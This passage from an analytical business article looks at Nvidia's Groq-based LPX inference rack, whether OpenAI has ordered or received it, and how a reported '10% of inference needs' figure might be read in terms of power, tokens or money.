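It is also unclear whether Nvidia meant to keep Groq away from OpenAI. Chip industry executives told Reuters that the hiring looked like an attempt to strengthen Nvidia's product range, and Nvidia said that Groq's technology complemented its plans. Either way, Nvidia removed a possible competitor for OpenAI's business and gained technology it could offer OpenAI itself.

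Some of Groq's former engineers have sued its board over the deal, according to Downing (2026) in *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*. They say the deal gave Nvidia both the LPU and the team that built it, and they accuse the board of keeping billions from other shareholders. The engineers have money at stake, and their allegations are about how Groq's owners shared the proceeds rather than about OpenAI. Still, their description of what Nvidia got fits the source's account. Downing also reports that Groq now plans to install Nvidia's LPX racks, which Nvidia developed from Groq's designs.

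### The Groq-based system and the 3 gigawatts

Nvidia had a Groq-based product ready to announce within three months. On 27 February 2026, the *Journal* reported that the company would present a new inference system with a Groq-designed chip at its March conference. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia is working on a top-secret AI inference chip* (2026) relays the *Journal*'s report that OpenAI had already had early access to the chip, would be among the first to adopt it and wanted it for Codex. Wccftech quotes the *Journal* as writing that OpenAI had "agreed to become one of the largest customers" for the processor.

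The *Journal* attributed this to unnamed people. Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report, and neither Nvidia nor OpenAI had responded to its questions when it published *Nvidia plans new chip to speed AI processing, WSJ reports* (2026). The March launch confirmed that the system existed, but nothing has yet confirmed that OpenAI placed an order or how large it was.

On the day of the *Journal*'s report, OpenAI announced $110 billion in new investment, including $30 billion from Nvidia (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). Two days earlier, The Energy Mag had reported Nvidia's warning in its annual filing that the deal might not go through. The $30 billion was less than a third of the maximum in the September 2025 plan and, unlike the plan, OpenAI's announcement didn't tie the money to the installation of each gigawatt. At the valuation OpenAI gave, $30 billion would buy about 3.6% of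 the company.

In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that it would use 3 gigawatts "of dedicated inference capacity and 2 GW of training on Vera Rubin systems". It isn't clear from the wording whether "on Vera Rubin systems" applies to both numbers or only to the training capacity, and OpenAI didn't mention Groq.

Journalists interpreted the sentence differently. Wccftech wrote that the 3 gigawatts would "likely" come from the Groq-based system, though its headline stated this as fact. Converge Digest reported both numbers as Vera Rubin capacity. Converge Digest's interpretation is closer to the sentence's wording and makes more technical sense, because Nvidia designed LPX mainly to work beside Rubin GPUs. A purchase of 3 gigawatts of Groq-based systems would therefore include many GPUs.

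The two interpretations may also overlap. Nvidia (2026) launched the product on 16 March as the Groq 3 LPX rack, one of five racks in the Vera Rubin platform. OpenAI's 3 gigawatts of "Vera Rubin systems" could therefore include some LPX racks, but OpenAI hasn't published the mix.

At the launch, Nvidia promised the LPX racks for the second half of 2026 but named no customer for them. It listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral among the developers looking to use Vera Rubin. Altman said the platform would let OpenAI run more powerful agents and "deliver faster, more reliable systems", but he did not mention LPX. OpenAI might have been expected to mention any agreement to become one of the largest LPX customers, but large buyers often keep their orders private.

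### Has OpenAI received any?

In August, Nvidia announced that LPX had entered full production and that Nebius, which rents out AI computing, was the first customer to commit to it (Wheatley, 2026, *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production*). Nvidia promoted the rack by citing its speed record on the small Gemma model and said it responded four times as fast as rival platforms on work where delays matter.

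"Full production" doesn't mean that customers have the machines. Nvidia used the phrase in March for all seven of the platform's new chips, including the LPU, and five months later for the rack. Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA (NVDA)’s $20 Billion Groq Bet Goes Live This Year*, relaying a CNBC report, said that Nebius would deploy the racks "later this year".

If Nebius was the first to commit in August, that seems to conflict with OpenAI having agreed in February to be one of the largest customers. Nvidia may have meant the first customer it could name. OpenAI may also plan to rent LPX racks from a cloud company, as it already rents Nvidia's GPUs from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, in which case the cloud company would be the customer. Or the February agreement may have been a statement of intent that OpenAI hadn't yet turned into an order.

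Later announcements don't settle the matter. In the highlights of its November results, Nvidia reported that its GPU rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, had shipped, but didn't mention LPX. The largest cloud companies had that rack in use within about a month, half the time the previous generation took, according to Kerravala (2026) in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*. On 1 December, Nvidia was still introducing LPX to a conference audience in Washington, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Introduces Groq 3 LPX, Highlights OpenShell for AI-Agent Security*.

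OpenAI's products show no sign of LPX either. Its fast version of GPT-6 Astra runs on Blackwell GPUs. OpenAI has probably tested LPX, given the *Journal*'s report of early access, and it could have received racks without announcing them. But if OpenAI were already using them to serve customers, Nvidia would have had a strong reason to say so, because the news could have countered the bad publicity from OpenAI's reported complaint about speed.

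### What the source said about 10%

One source told Reuters that OpenAI needed "new hardware that would eventually provide about 10% of OpenAI's inference computing needs". The figure is a share of OpenAI's future needs for inference only, which will presumably be much larger than they are now. Reuters gave no date for it.

Reuters didn't name a supplier for the 10%. Its sentence about the 10% directly follows one about Nvidia's slow answers, so the new hardware was presumably meant to be faster. It could be Cerebras's wafers, Groq's LPUs, Jalapeño or even a new Nvidia GPU. OpenAI had announced its Cerebras contract nearly three weeks before the article, and Reuters didn't say whether the 10% included that contract or was needed on top of it.

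Reuters itself seems to have been the first to mention the 10% and the Groq-based system in the same article. Its story about the *Journal*'s report said that Nvidia was building a system for OpenAI and others, then repeated the 10% as background a few lines later. It didn't say that the system would supply that share, although a reader could easily infer it. Wccftech linked the Groq-based system to the 3 gigawatts but didn't mention the 10%.

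In SiliconANGLE's article on the Groq-based chip, the analyst Holger Mueller mentions reports that Google wanted to do 10% of Nvidia's business. That figure is about Google's sales of its own chips and is unrelated to the 10% of OpenAI's needs.

### How much hardware is 10%?

The source didn't say whether the 10% was a share of power, tokens or money. Power is the most natural choice, since OpenAI orders capacity by power. The 750 megawatts OpenAI ordered from Cerebras would be 10% of a 7.5-gigawatt inference fleet.

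OpenAI hasn't said how much power its inference fleet uses, but its announcements give some idea of the scale. The table treats the Cerebras order as an addition to Nvidia capacity and leaves out everything else, including the older GPUs OpenAI already uses.

| Total inference capacity | How it is calculated | 10% of the total | Share that Cerebras's 750 MW would supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75 GW | Nvidia's 3 GW for inference, plus Cerebras | 375 MW | 20% |
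| 6.75 GW | Three-fifths of the 10 GW planned in September 2025, plus Cerebras | 675 MW | 11% |
| 7.5 GW | The size at which Cerebras supplies exactly 10% | 750 MW | 10% |
| 30 GW | The size at which 3 GW is exactly 10% | 3,000 MW | 2.5% |

The second row assumes that OpenAI would use three-fifths of the 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems in its letter of intent for inference, the same share as in the 5 gigawatts announced in February. The result is close to 10%, so the source may have been describing the Cerebras order, which OpenAI had already placed. The match could also be chance, especially because the result depends on that assumption.

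The last row suggests that not all 3 gigawatts are Groq-based. If they were, and also made up the 10%, OpenAI would need 30 gigawatts for inference alone, three times the total in the September plan. At 10% of power, the Groq-based part would more likely be a few hundred megawatts.

That part is hard to count, though, because LPX racks work together with GPU racks. If OpenAI counted the combined system as new hardware, much of the 10% would be Rubin GPUs. If it counted only the LPUs, the fast service would use more than 10% of the fleet's power.

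### If the 10% means tokens

Fast hardware usually produces fewer tokens from the same power. If it uses a share *p* of the fleet's power and produces *r* times as many tokens per megawatt as the rest, then:

share of tokens = (*p* × *r*) ÷ (*p* × *r* + 1 − *p*)

| Tokens per megawatt, compared with the rest of the fleet | Share of tokens from 10% of the power | Power needed for 10% of the tokens | The same in a 7.5 GW fleet |
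|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10% | 10% | 0.75 GW |
| One-third | 3.6% | 25% | 1.9 GW |
| One-tenth | 1.1% | 53% | 3.9 GW |

The ratio of one-tenth isn't extreme, given how steeply the cost per token rose with speed in SemiAnalysis's tests.

Nvidia claims that LPX does much better. At the launch it said that LPX and Vera Rubin together deliver up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt on models with a trillion parameters. The baseline is probably GPUs running at very high speed, where they produce very few tokens, rather than GPUs at their peak throughput. In OpenAI's comparison with Jalapeño, for example, Nvidia's GB300 at its top speed had 1% of its peak throughput. A 35-fold improvement on that would be 35% of the peak, which is roughly the middle row of the table. The GB300 is an older machine, so this is only an illustration.

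If the 10% is a share of tokens, the 3-gigawatt interpretation becomes possible again. In a 7.5-gigawatt fleet, 3 gigawatts of fast machines would produce 10% of the tokens if they made one-sixth as many per megawatt as the rest. But a company is unlikely to plan to use 40% of its inference power to produce 10% of its tokens.

### If it means money

If the 10% is a share of spending, it would buy about 10% of the power as long as fast hardware costs about the same per megawatt as ordinary hardware. The $20 billion Cerebras contract would be a tenth of $200 billion. If fast hardware cost twice as much per megawatt, 10% of the spending would buy only about 5% of the power, or 395 megawatts in a 7.5-gigawatt fleet.

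The source probably didn't mean 10% of revenue, which would be an odd way to measure computing needs. If the source did, the 10% could represent very few tokens. OpenAI sells the Ultrafast version of GPT-6.1 Sol at six times the standard price. If all its fast tokens sold at that multiple, 1.8% of tokens would bring in 10% of token revenue. Nvidia uses this argument to sell LPX, promising "up to 10x more revenue opportunity" to companies that charge extra for speed.

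If the 10% is measured by power, OpenAI may not need LPX to reach it. Claw Times reported that Cerebras was due to deliver 250 megawatts in 2026, which would be 10% of a 2.5-gigawatt fleet. If OpenAI also took up its option on another 1.25 gigawatts, Cerebras alone could cover the 10% until the fleet reached 20 gigawatts. Nvidia's best chance is that Cerebras has been short of powered buildings for its machines, while OpenAI already has 3 gigawatts of inference capacity coming from Nvidia that could include LPX racks.
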